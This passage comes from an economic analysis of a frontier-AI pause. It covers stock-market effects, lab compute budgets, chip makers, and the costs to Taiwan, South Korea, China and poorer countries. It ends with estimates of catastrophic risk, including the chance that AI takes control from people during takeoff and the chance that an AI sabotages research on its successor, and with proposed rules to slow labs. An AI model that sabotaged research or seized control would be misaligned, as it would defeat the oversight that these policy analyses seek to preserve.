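| AI's role in economic growth | One technology among several, to the dominant one | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training | 25% to 80% | 22.2% to 31.2% |
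| Yearly growth in available compute | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| Easy improvements still to be found | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |

When the first two assumptions change together, the fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%. That range somewhat understates the uncertainty, because every test uses the same forecast of 30% growth and the same share prices before the pause.

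A four-year pause lowers share prices by only about two percentage points more than a one-year pause, which would be very strange if the pause itself caused most of the fall. The model's revenue figures also suggest that it doesn't.

In those figures, AI revenue without a pause grows from $930 billion in 2027 to $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world economy produces today. With a pause, revenue falls by 2% in 2028, then grows again and reaches $26 trillion in 2040. The shortfall over the whole period totals about $543 trillion before discounting, but only $1.8 trillion of that, or 0.3%, occurs during the two years of the pause.

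The rest has two overlapping causes. If revenue grew at its no-pause rates from 2030, the shortfall would be about $326 trillion, because AI companies would start from a lower level. If there were no pause but the slower growth began in 2030 anyway, the shortfall would be about $433 trillion. So the permanent regulation does more harm to AI companies than the pause before it. Even the mildest version that Bayesian Investor tried keeps progress at 75% of its unrestricted speed, so none of the versions includes a pause that ends completely.

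### $839 trillion or $20 trillion

The model also outputs an "Implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which is 42 times the immediate $20.02 trillion fall in share values.

The smaller number is the total that the five groups in the first table lose on the day. The four AI groups lose $15.8 trillion and other firms lose $4.2 trillion.

The larger number, $839.51 trillion, is 7.5 times the revenue lost up to 2040, which is worth $111.93 trillion when discounted to the present. The program apparently uses 7.5 as a price-to-sales ratio. Investors apply such ratios to one year's sales. A company with sales of $10 billion a year might be worth $75 billion because buyers expect the sales to continue for many years. But the $111.93 trillion already includes 13 years of sales, so multiplying it by 7.5 counts future sales several times. The result also can't be right because the AI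 companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause, and their shareholders can't lose more than that.

The $111.93 trillion is lost sales, and shareholders only get the profits. At profit margins of 15% to 20%, lost profit would be $17 trillion to $22 trillion, fairly close to the $15.8 trillion fall in AI shares. The $20 trillion is therefore at least consistent with the rest of the model. It doesn't measure the world's loss, though, because some of the lost profit would go to customers as lower prices.

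### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, although no AI pause was in effect. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) puts the loss at $3.2 trillion. Both figures are about a sixth of the model's predictions for the first reaction to a pause.

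Shares in companies that build or rent out data centres fell furthest. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers dropped as much as 11.2% during the day. Nvidia fell 9%, AMD 15% and the cloud company CoreWeave 12%, and the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. CoreWeave and two similar companies, Nebius and IREN, had already lost more than 30% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

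Investors attributed the fall to worries about financing and about whether AI spending would pay off. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links it to the midterm elections two days earlier, when voters rejected data centres. According to Reuters, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028. CoreWeave's shares fell even though a construction pause should raise the rents on its existing data centres, which suggests that investors value it mainly for those it has yet to build.

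The sell-off makes the model's 50% falls in chip shares easier to believe, since a fear about construction took a tenth off prices in a day. It also weakens the model's assumption that share prices before a pause would be sound. If AI shares fall a long way before 2028 for other reasons, a pause would have less value left to destroy, and an estimate that starts from the peak would wrongly include those earlier losses in the pause's effect.

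In September the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 147 points after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). That fall, about half a percent, is a small piece of evidence about how investors react to talk of a slowdown. If investors had believed that a pause would cut share prices by 27.8%, the fall would mean they now thought a pause about two percentage points more likely. They may instead have thought a pause quite likely but much less harmful, and one day's prices aren't enough to tell which.

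### How labs divide their compute

A frontier lab would lose future sales under a pause, but it would also stop paying for much of its research. The amount it could save depends on how it uses its compute.

The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in that period, compared with at most 38% in 2025. The rest went to research, model development, Anthropic's own use of its models and free users.

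Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16.3 billion in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half to serve customers in 2025. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they sold shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI has separated out their compute costs.

| Developer and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for customers | Research share |
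|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to $6.5 billion or slightly more, including free and internal use | At most $2.4 billion | Probably below or near 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

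The smaller developers spend the largest share on research because they have few customers. Z.ai's research compute cost almost seven times its revenue of $27 million.

Suppose a pause had cut Anthropic's spending on research compute by $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its spending on compute that didn't serve paying customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the company's adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and some other costs, as $1.62 billion. With the same revenue, the cut would have raised that profit to about $6 billion. But a 27% fall in Anthropic's prices would have cancelled the whole saving.

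The saving would also be hard to realize. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate of spending, $441 billion would pay for about 20 years of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic committed to this much because it expects to keep growing very fast, and it would owe the money even if a pause slowed its growth.

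Anthropic could use some of the spare compute to serve customers. It describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded what it could supply. As Gan points out, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it might end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Labs would therefore do best under a pause if demand for existing models kept growing and prices held up.

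### Catching up to the cap

Prices would hold up only if rivals couldn't offer equally good models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid at least six times the cost of the compute they used. Some of the difference covers staff and the cloud companies' share of revenue, but much of it funds research into the next model. Customers pay this much because Anthropic's models are better than cheaper ones.

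A cap set at a fixed level of capability would erode that advantage, because the leading lab would have to stop at the cap while the labs behind it could keep training until they reached it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American frontier development paused. In a two-year pause, that would leave about 18 months in which several companies sold equally good models.

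Open-weight developers would push prices down even further. Once one of them published an AI model at the level of the cap, any company with chips could run it and sell the results without having to recover the cost of training. Competition would then drive the price towards the cost of the compute, and most of the leading labs' rent would go to their customers. Under this kind of cap, the model's 68.9% fall for frontier labs seems plausible.

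A ceiling on training compute could have the opposite effect. The ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far too low for training a new frontier model, but companies that already had one could keep selling it. Nobody else could legally train a model as good by the same methods. This exemption, known as grandfathering, would protect the incumbents from new competitors, though they would still compete with one another and with open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

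If a government gave free frontier licences to the five companies that had trained frontier models before the pause, it would also be giving them the income from scarcity. It could instead auction the licences, which would give taxpayers some of that income, or license any company that met the safety rules.

Bayesian Investor doesn't specify any of this. In the model, the pause begins in 2028 but its threshold is roughly the best AI released in 2026, so labs would presumably already be selling better models from 2027. If they could keep selling those models, rivals couldn't legally match them during the pause, and the labs' shares might fall much less than 68.9%.

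A global cap would also remove one threat to each lab, that of losing customers to a rival that builds better AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow the frontier on its own. Part of its research spending therefore goes toward keeping up. If a cap held every lab back, Anthropic would still lose the growth it hoped for, but it wouldn't lose its customers to a faster rival.

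### Chip makers and firms that build on AI

Chip makers would lose orders under any of these rules, and orders would fall by a larger percentage than chip use. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, with 75 running models for customers and 25 doing research and training. Companies want 60% more chips every year and replace a fifth of the old ones, so they order 80 in a normal year. If a pause then cuts research and training by 90% while customer use keeps growing by 60%, companies need about 122 chips. They have 80 left after retiring the old ones, so they order only 42. Orders fall by almost half, although research and training used only a quarter of the chips.

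In the second year, orders would be only about a quarter lower than without the pause, because companies would have used up the spare chips. A short pause followed by a full recovery therefore couldn't easily justify a 56.2% fall in chip makers' shares. That fall would be easier to explain if customers' use grew by only 30% in the first year, because orders would then fall by three-quarters.

Frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* names smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as video recommendation systems, as likely users of the rest. That demand gives chip makers some protection if a limit covers only frontier models. A treaty that also restricted who could own chips would remove much of that protection.

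A pause would give firms that build products on frontier models time to improve them, which they rarely have today. A company that spends a year building software to check legal contracts now has to worry that the next model will do the whole job without it. During a pause, it could improve its product without that worry, and if rival labs caught up to the cap, it would also pay less for the model. Its competitors would pay less too, so most of the saving would probably go to the lawyers who buy the software.

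Bayesian Investor still expects shares in such firms to fall by 43.6%, presumably because investors value them for what future models would let them sell. But a firm with a useful product and paying customers might earn more during a pause than it would have without one, while a firm that needed a much better model to have a product at all might close.

Each of these effects depends on details that the words "cap" and "pause" leave open.

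| Effect | Rule that would produce it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs save money on research | A limit on experiments as well as final training runs, for all labs | Contracts that labs can't cancel or use for customers |
| Rivals catch up and prices fall | A cap on capability, with free development below it | A compute ceiling too low to train a model as good as the best existing ones |
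| Chip makers lose orders | Any limit that greatly reduces training | Very fast growth in customers' use of AI |
| Firms building on AI get stability | Existing models stay on sale | Governments ordering companies to withdraw models |
| Incumbents keep their high prices | Exemptions or free licences for existing models only | Equally good open-weight models |

A government can't promise all five, because the same rule can't both let rivals catch up and protect the incumbents. Labs and their customers therefore have reason to support different designs.

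### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for more than two weeks. The order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for selected customers. The ban applied inside and outside the US and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

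CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order didn't tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

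The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

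Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models or switch to rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers switched or what the interruption cost them. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so even halting all sales for 18 days would have cost it roughly $2.3 billion. The true loss must have been much smaller, because most of its products stayed on sale.

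Anthropic's later results don't show the loss either. Almost all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition, customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, and a rule that Anthropic must keep Fable users' data for 30 days.

This withdrawal is a poor small-scale test of a training cap. It took away models that people were already using, without warning, while rivals went on selling theirs and Anthropic could still train new ones. A cap would usually leave existing models on sale and prevent or delay better ones from every company. A withdrawal disrupts customers immediately, as they rewrite software and move work to another model, while the losses from a cap build up slowly, as people go without models they have never used.

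Fable's customers had also had only three days to come to depend on it. If a government withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, the disruption would be far worse. A firm that fears this may keep a second supplier ready or run an open-weight model on its own computers, which costs money even if the withdrawal never happens. A pause would therefore give firms stability only if they trusted governments not to withdraw existing models. A treaty that set its cap below the level of models already on sale, and made companies withdraw them, would impose the costs of both a withdrawal and a cap.

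## How the costs would fall on different countries

At first, a global pause would probably hurt Taiwan and South Korea most relative to the size of their economies, because they make much of the hardware that AI companies buy. The US would lose more in dollars, and the poorest countries would lose very little until later. Some of these losses are transfers between countries. If a pause made memory chips cheaper, Korean chip makers would lose what American and European data centres saved, and South Korea's government would weigh that loss in deciding whether to sign a treaty.

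### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, and expects exports of $938.6 billion (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). Electronic components, together with computing and communications equipment, made up 83% of October's exports, according to ministry figures (EconoTimes, *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). The US bought 34% of Taiwan's exports that month (何, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, 2026).

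South Korea's exports reached $121.64 billion in November 2026, double the figure a year earlier, and chips made up 51.8% of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) puts exports at about half of the South Korean economy, so chip exports equal roughly a quarter of it. The country's income from chips is smaller, because chip makers spend part of the revenue on foreign materials and machines. Some of the chips also go into phones and cars.

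Much of the increase came from higher prices. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, explains that memory chips are scarce, so Korean companies earn more from the same number of them. The contract price of one common type rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. Part of this income is economic rent, which a pause could remove by ending the shortage, even if South Korea sold as many chips as before. New factories would probably bring prices down eventually anyway, so a pause would cause only the loss before then.

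In June, Bloomberg Economics simulated an AI crash in which American shares fall by 20% and companies stop building data centres. Taiwan loses about 4% of its GDP in the first year and South Korea more than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026). Taiwan's government expects growth of 6.51% in 2027, so such a loss would still leave the economy growing by about 2.5%. But the simulation may understate Taiwan's exposure today, because the government raised its 2026 growth forecast by more than two percentage points between August and November in response to AI demand.

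South Korea's main share index had already fallen 41% from its June peak by mid-October, according to *Asian AI bubble bursts* (Roberts, 2026). Exports still reached a record in November, so a fall in share prices doesn't show that orders have stopped.

### Why the US would lose less growth than it spends

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians mostly calculate it from what people buy:

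GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G include spending on foreign goods, which the country didn't produce.

Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. If a halt cancels the project, the US loses $4 billion of production and foreign suppliers lose $6 billion of sales.

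*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracts imported equipment from technology investment's contribution to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Before the subtraction, technology investment appeared to add more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter. After it, the contribution was almost 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, so the boom in AI investment was not what kept the economy growing for most of the year. The White House economists' figure of 1.3% for the first half of 2025 apparently does not subtract imports.

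A halt could reduce growth by more than these contributions suggest, because growth depends on the change in investment. Suppose the American part of AI investment is 1.2% of GDP and would have risen to 1.5% next year. If a training halt cuts it to 0.9%, the economy ends up 0.6% smaller than it would have been, although investment fell by only 0.3% of GDP.

The trade figures may also miss some American income. Nvidia designs its chips in the US and has them made in Asia, and much of the price of a chip is Nvidia's profit, which a halt would also reduce. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the national accounts may not record all of that profit as American production.

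Finished data centres also add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of top-end chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A training halt would leave much of this income in place if customers kept using existing models, but it would remove spending on training, which counts as investment in research. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion on research compute in 2025, or 0.04% of US GDP. That spending has grown quickly since, and other American labs also train models, but the total is still small for an economy of $30 trillion.

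### Three forecasts of an AI downturn

Capital Economics, a research firm, concluded in November 2026 that a fall in AI investment would slow US growth but probably wouldn't cause a recession if demand for AI services stayed firm. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, put the loss at about 0.3 percentage points of growth and expected more damage in countries that supply equipment, particularly Taiwan and South Korea. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives the firm's reasons for expecting a limited effect on the US: data centres take a long time to build, so work already under way would continue; much of the hardware is imported; and technology companies haven't hired many people they would have to lay off.

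Other forecasters expect worse. The table compares Capital Economics' view with the Bloomberg simulation and an October report by TS Lombard, another research firm. 董 summarises the TS Lombard report in *AI崩盘终极推演*.

| Forecaster | What goes wrong | Effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | AI investment falls | Growth about 0.3 points lower, with a recession unlikely if demand for AI services holds |
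| Bloomberg Economics | Shares fall by 20%, lenders charge more and data-centre construction stops | Growth 1.5 points lower, with two quarters of contraction |
| TS Lombard | Shares fall by 30% and AI investment collapses | GDP about 2% lower, with a mild recession and about 800,000 jobs lost in data-centre construction |

The forecasts differ mainly because the second and third include a stock-market crash. Shares make up almost 40% of American households' net worth, and the ten largest companies make up almost 40% of the S&P 500, according to 臺灣郵報's *《經濟學人》示警AI泡沫若破台灣衝擊恐更大* (2026). In Bayesian Investor's model, a pause immediately destroys $20 trillion of share value. If Americans lost $15 trillion of that and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $450 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. Capital Economics also names falling share prices as a risk, so its 0.3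 points is best read as the cost of a pause that doesn't frighten investors much.

### A treaty is not a crash

All three forecasts describe a market downturn in which investors decide that AI won't earn enough. A treaty would stop training even if AI were very profitable. Customers would still want existing models, and companies could move chips from training to inference. Demand for AI services might therefore be more likely to hold up, which is Capital Economics' condition, under a treaty than in a crash.

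A crash also tends to limit itself, because chips and data centres become cheap and eventually somebody buys them. In Bloomberg's simulation, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates three or four times. Central banks could do the same under a treaty, but cheap loans and cheap chips wouldn't bring back a use that governments had banned. However, governments could announce a treaty years ahead, which would give chip makers time to cancel new factories before spending the money.

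A crash would bankrupt indebted companies first and might leave Google and Microsoft training as before, while a treaty would stop training at the richest companies too. If the treaty limited who could own chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, Taiwan and South Korea would also lose some orders for chips used in inference.

Capital Economics expects the level of AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a treaty. If a pause began that year, people would blame it for some losses that would have happened anyway.

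### China

China's best models are some months behind the leading American ones, and the country has much less compute. The US had about 74% of the world's AI compute in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), though this is a rough figure from a dataset covering only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing clusters. American companies invested $109 billion in AI in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though the Chinese government spent perhaps $56 billion in 2025.

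China also plays a large part in the hardware trade. It bought $30.62 billion of South Korean goods in November 2026, while the US bought $26.22 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Roberts reports that an index of Chinese AI and chip companies fell 40% between July and late October. Chinese investors could therefore also lose a lot from a pause, but somewhat less than they could have in the summer.

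One Chinese objection to a pause is that it would keep China permanently behind the United States. The objection is strong if a treaty limits the compute used for training but exempts existing models, because Chinese companies couldn't legally train models to match the best American ones. China would also have to let foreigners inspect its data centres under a treaty that kept it behind.

A cap on capability would do nearly the opposite. Chinese companies could catch up in perhaps six months, and the US would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that loss as a drawback of the treaty they propose.

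China's choice also depends on what its leaders expect to happen without a pause. If AI systems start doing most AI research, the country with three times as much compute as everyone else combined could run far more of them, and a six-month lead might grow into one that China could never close. In that case, even a pause that kept China six months behind would be good for it. If its leaders think Chinese companies will catch up soon anyway, the same pause would look to them like a way to keep China behind. They may also want the economic growth from AI, which the Council of Economic Advisers argues may be especially important to China because its economy has slowed.

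American leaders face the same question as the ones who are ahead. They give up the most by pausing if they expect to keep their lead safely, and the least if they expect China to catch up or expect nobody to control the AI that gets built.

### Rich countries that mainly buy AI

Limits on frontier AI would strand little capital in most of Europe. Private investors put roughly $50 billion into AI in the European Union between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the US. In Bloomberg's simulation, European countries lose less than the US because they depend less on AI for growth, though they still lose when Americans buy less.

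These countries might save money on AI during a pause, but the savings could be much smaller than the growth they give up. Suppose a country's firms pay American AI companies $10 billion a year, and prices fall by 30% because rivals catch up to a cap. The country saves $3 billion, which the American companies lose. But if its economy is worth $3 trillion and AI would have added half a percentage point to its growth, the pause also costs it $15 billion in the first year, and cheaper AI makes up for only a fifth of that.

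Countries that use AI heavily have more to lose from limits. Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude the most per person, and their firms may profit sooner from better models. Most rich countries also supply the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML sells machines for making chips, and Japan's exports grew by a fifth in the year to September, helped by the AI boom, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

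### Poorer countries

Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, while middle-income countries accounted for about half, according to World Bank research cited by the Council of Economic Advisers. Many people in the poorest countries lack reliable electricity, a good internet connection or a model that works well in their language, and a better model could help only with the last of these. People there also own very few AI shares or data centres, so a pause would cost them little in its first year.

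Poorer countries could lose more later. A year's delay in a malaria drug would fall almost entirely on them. If the Sierra Leone trial is a guide, a country with too few teachers might gain a lot from better AI tutors. An extra $100 also matters much more to a family living on $1,000 a year than to one living on $80,000, so a loss that looks small in a world total can do more harm than it seems.

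Existing models would soften this loss for a while. Many developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and the Council of Economic Advisers suggests that they could also use AI mainly through phones. A country that needs ten years to put the 2026 models into wide use would lose little if a short pause delayed newer ones. A catastrophe would be as likely to kill its people as anyone else's, so it would share fully in any safety the pause provided.

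Some developing countries supply AI hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the US imported many of its servers from Mexico and Vietnam in 2025. The World Bank has raised its 2026 growth forecast for East Asia and the Pacific to 4.5%, partly because of AI manufacturing, according to International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026). A pause would affect these countries quickly, and a badly handled one could also harm other developing countries. In the International Monetary Fund's worst AI scenario, investors lose confidence, world growth in 2028 falls by up to 1.3 percentage points, and rich and poor countries both suffer.

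### Would a pause narrow the gap between nations?

During the Industrial Revolution, the countries that industrialised first became far richer than the rest, a gap historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second one. It finds that the US leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third, and that richer countries generally adopt AI faster.

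AI could plausibly hurt poorer countries. Many have grown through low-paid work, for example in clothing factories and call centres. If machines do that work more cheaply, companies have less reason to invest in those countries. The council cites estimates by Alonso and colleagues in which the gap between rich and poor countries widens if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers.

Some of the council's own evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Microsoft found that the best models from seven countries, with the US first and Israel last, were within 11 months of one another. Many poorer countries have also grown faster than rich ones over the past 25 years. The council wrote its report partly to promote American dominance in AI, so it had reason to emphasise the American lead.

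Even if AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries, stopping AI might not help the poor ones. In the hypothetical example below, the rich country grows by 2% a year without AI and the poor one by 4%. AI adds two percentage points to growth in the rich country and half a point in the poor one.

| | Income per person, rich country | Income per person, poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
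| Today | $80,000 | $2,000 | 40 to 1 |
| In ten years, with AI's contribution | $118,400 | $3,110 | 38 to 1 |
| In ten years, without it | $97,500 | $2,960 | 33 to 1 |

A ten-year halt that removed all of AI's contribution would narrow the income gap between the two countries, but the average person in the poor country would have about $150 a year less. If AI instead added two percentage points to growth in both countries, the ratio of their incomes would be 33 to 1 with or without the halt, and the poor country would lose about $620 per person.

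A treaty that froze the number of chips in each country might also preserve the gap, because the US would keep most of the world's compute and latecomers would have to rent it. Poorer countries already make a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

So far, the clearest gap from the AI boom is between economies that sell the hardware and those that don't. In *Don't expect the rising tide of AI to lift all boats*, Rowley (2026) expects economies linked to high-tech supply chains to do well while much of the world faces unequal outcomes and instability. *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (Morningstar, 2026) quotes the chief economist of Amro, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, describing the region's growth as "genuine momentum, but it is uneven". A pause would narrow this gap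 mainly by making Taiwan and South Korea poorer.

### Paying countries to join

The closest precedent for compensation is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Poorer countries objected to paying for replacements when richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund through which richer countries would cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

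Proposals for AI are much vaguer. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund to help poorer countries get compute and training, but it would not cover losses from a limit. No government seems to have offered to pay another for joining a pause.

The sums might be manageable. Taiwan's economy is worth roughly $1 trillion and South Korea's roughly $2 trillion, so Bloomberg's percentages imply first-year losses of about $40 billion each. Together, those losses equal a tenth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are spending on capital projects in 2026. The US could raise some of the money by auctioning licences for frontier models. Countries that saved money on chips and AI services could also contribute.

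Members could also guarantee chip makers a minimum number of orders and put the chips in monitored data centres that serve poorer countries. That would help both the chip makers and the users in those countries, but every extra chip would add to the compute that a government could seize for training if the treaty collapsed. The US could offer China chips that export controls now deny it, which might appeal to China more than money, but this would create the same problem.

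Any compensation fund would have to decide which losses to cover. South Korean chip makers are earning unusually high prices that may not last, so a fund that replaced every dollar of lost exports could also cover losses that would have happened without a treaty. It would also give countries a reason to build more chip factories before the treaty started.

A country's net cost matters because the country can get much of a treaty's safety without joining. Suppose a mid-sized country values the lower risk at $50 billion, and joining would cost it $20 billion. It gains $30 billion by joining. But if the others would go ahead without it, and it would still get $45 billion of the benefit, it does better by staying out. A payment for joining or a trade penalty for staying out would make joining the better choice if it were worth more than $15 billion. The US and China can't benefit by staying out,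 because there would be no global pause without both of them.

Taiwan has a small economy, but a pause would need its cooperation because its chip factories could supply anyone who wanted to break the treaty. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory, so the US and China might well negotiate a limit on Taiwan's most important export without letting Taiwan sign it.

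## How much catastrophic risk a year of pause would remove

A year's pause might remove 35 percentage points of catastrophic risk, or almost none. The amount depends on how dangerous AI would be without the pause and how much safety researchers could learn in a year, and nobody has measured either.

The high figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. Its example covers a takeoff period, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. Good regulation lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would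 be and how hard alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is.

The regulation in this example applies only in the United States, so it can gain about a year. American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but Chinese companies learn a lot from the outputs of American models and from American methods. If American progress stopped, they would lose much of that help. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to need about a year to catch up.

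### Four ways to slow a lab

A temporary pause, during which labs must use all their compute to serve customers, is the simplest of the group's four options. The government could impose it quickly, but the group sees it as a stopgap. Labs might stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so labs would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A lab that secretly used that share for capability research would pay the whole cost of results that its competitors could also use.

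Alternatively, labs could use only older models to help with AI research, for example models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. It also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

The group most favours a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. Unlike the other rules, this one would reward a lab for choosing a safer design by letting it move faster. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

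The 1% ceiling is less strict than it sounds. Three companies that each run a 1% risk a month have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months, close to the 40% in the example. Over 30 months, their combined risk would be about 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if somebody also limits the number of months. The AI Futures Project compares the ceiling with the American rule for aircraft, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

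### What AI 2040 leaves

The plan in *AI 2040* would provide much more time because China would slow down too. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause AI at expert level from 2035 to 2040. If researchers and the expert-level AIs helping them haven't solved alignment by then, the pause can continue.

Even under the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The planners think something like the plan has only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

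The 75% is the chance of an AI takeover in one 18-month period, while the 15% covers a plan that runs for more than a decade and includes inspections, published research and international limits on chips. The 60-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much risk the pause would remove.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) turned the worked example into a model that puts a value on each month of delay. At full speed, a lab in the model uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

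Capability research speeds up as the lab gets more compute and as its own models get better at research. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed. With the same compute, the models at the end of the takeoff period do research ten times as fast as those at the start. The lab therefore needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to expert-level AI and three months to cover the second.

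Safety research produces knowledge that benefits every later model. When a lab uses the usual 5% of its compute for safety research, each month of research removes 8.3% of the danger from all later models. Returns to more compute diminish sharply, so a lab that used all its compute for safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

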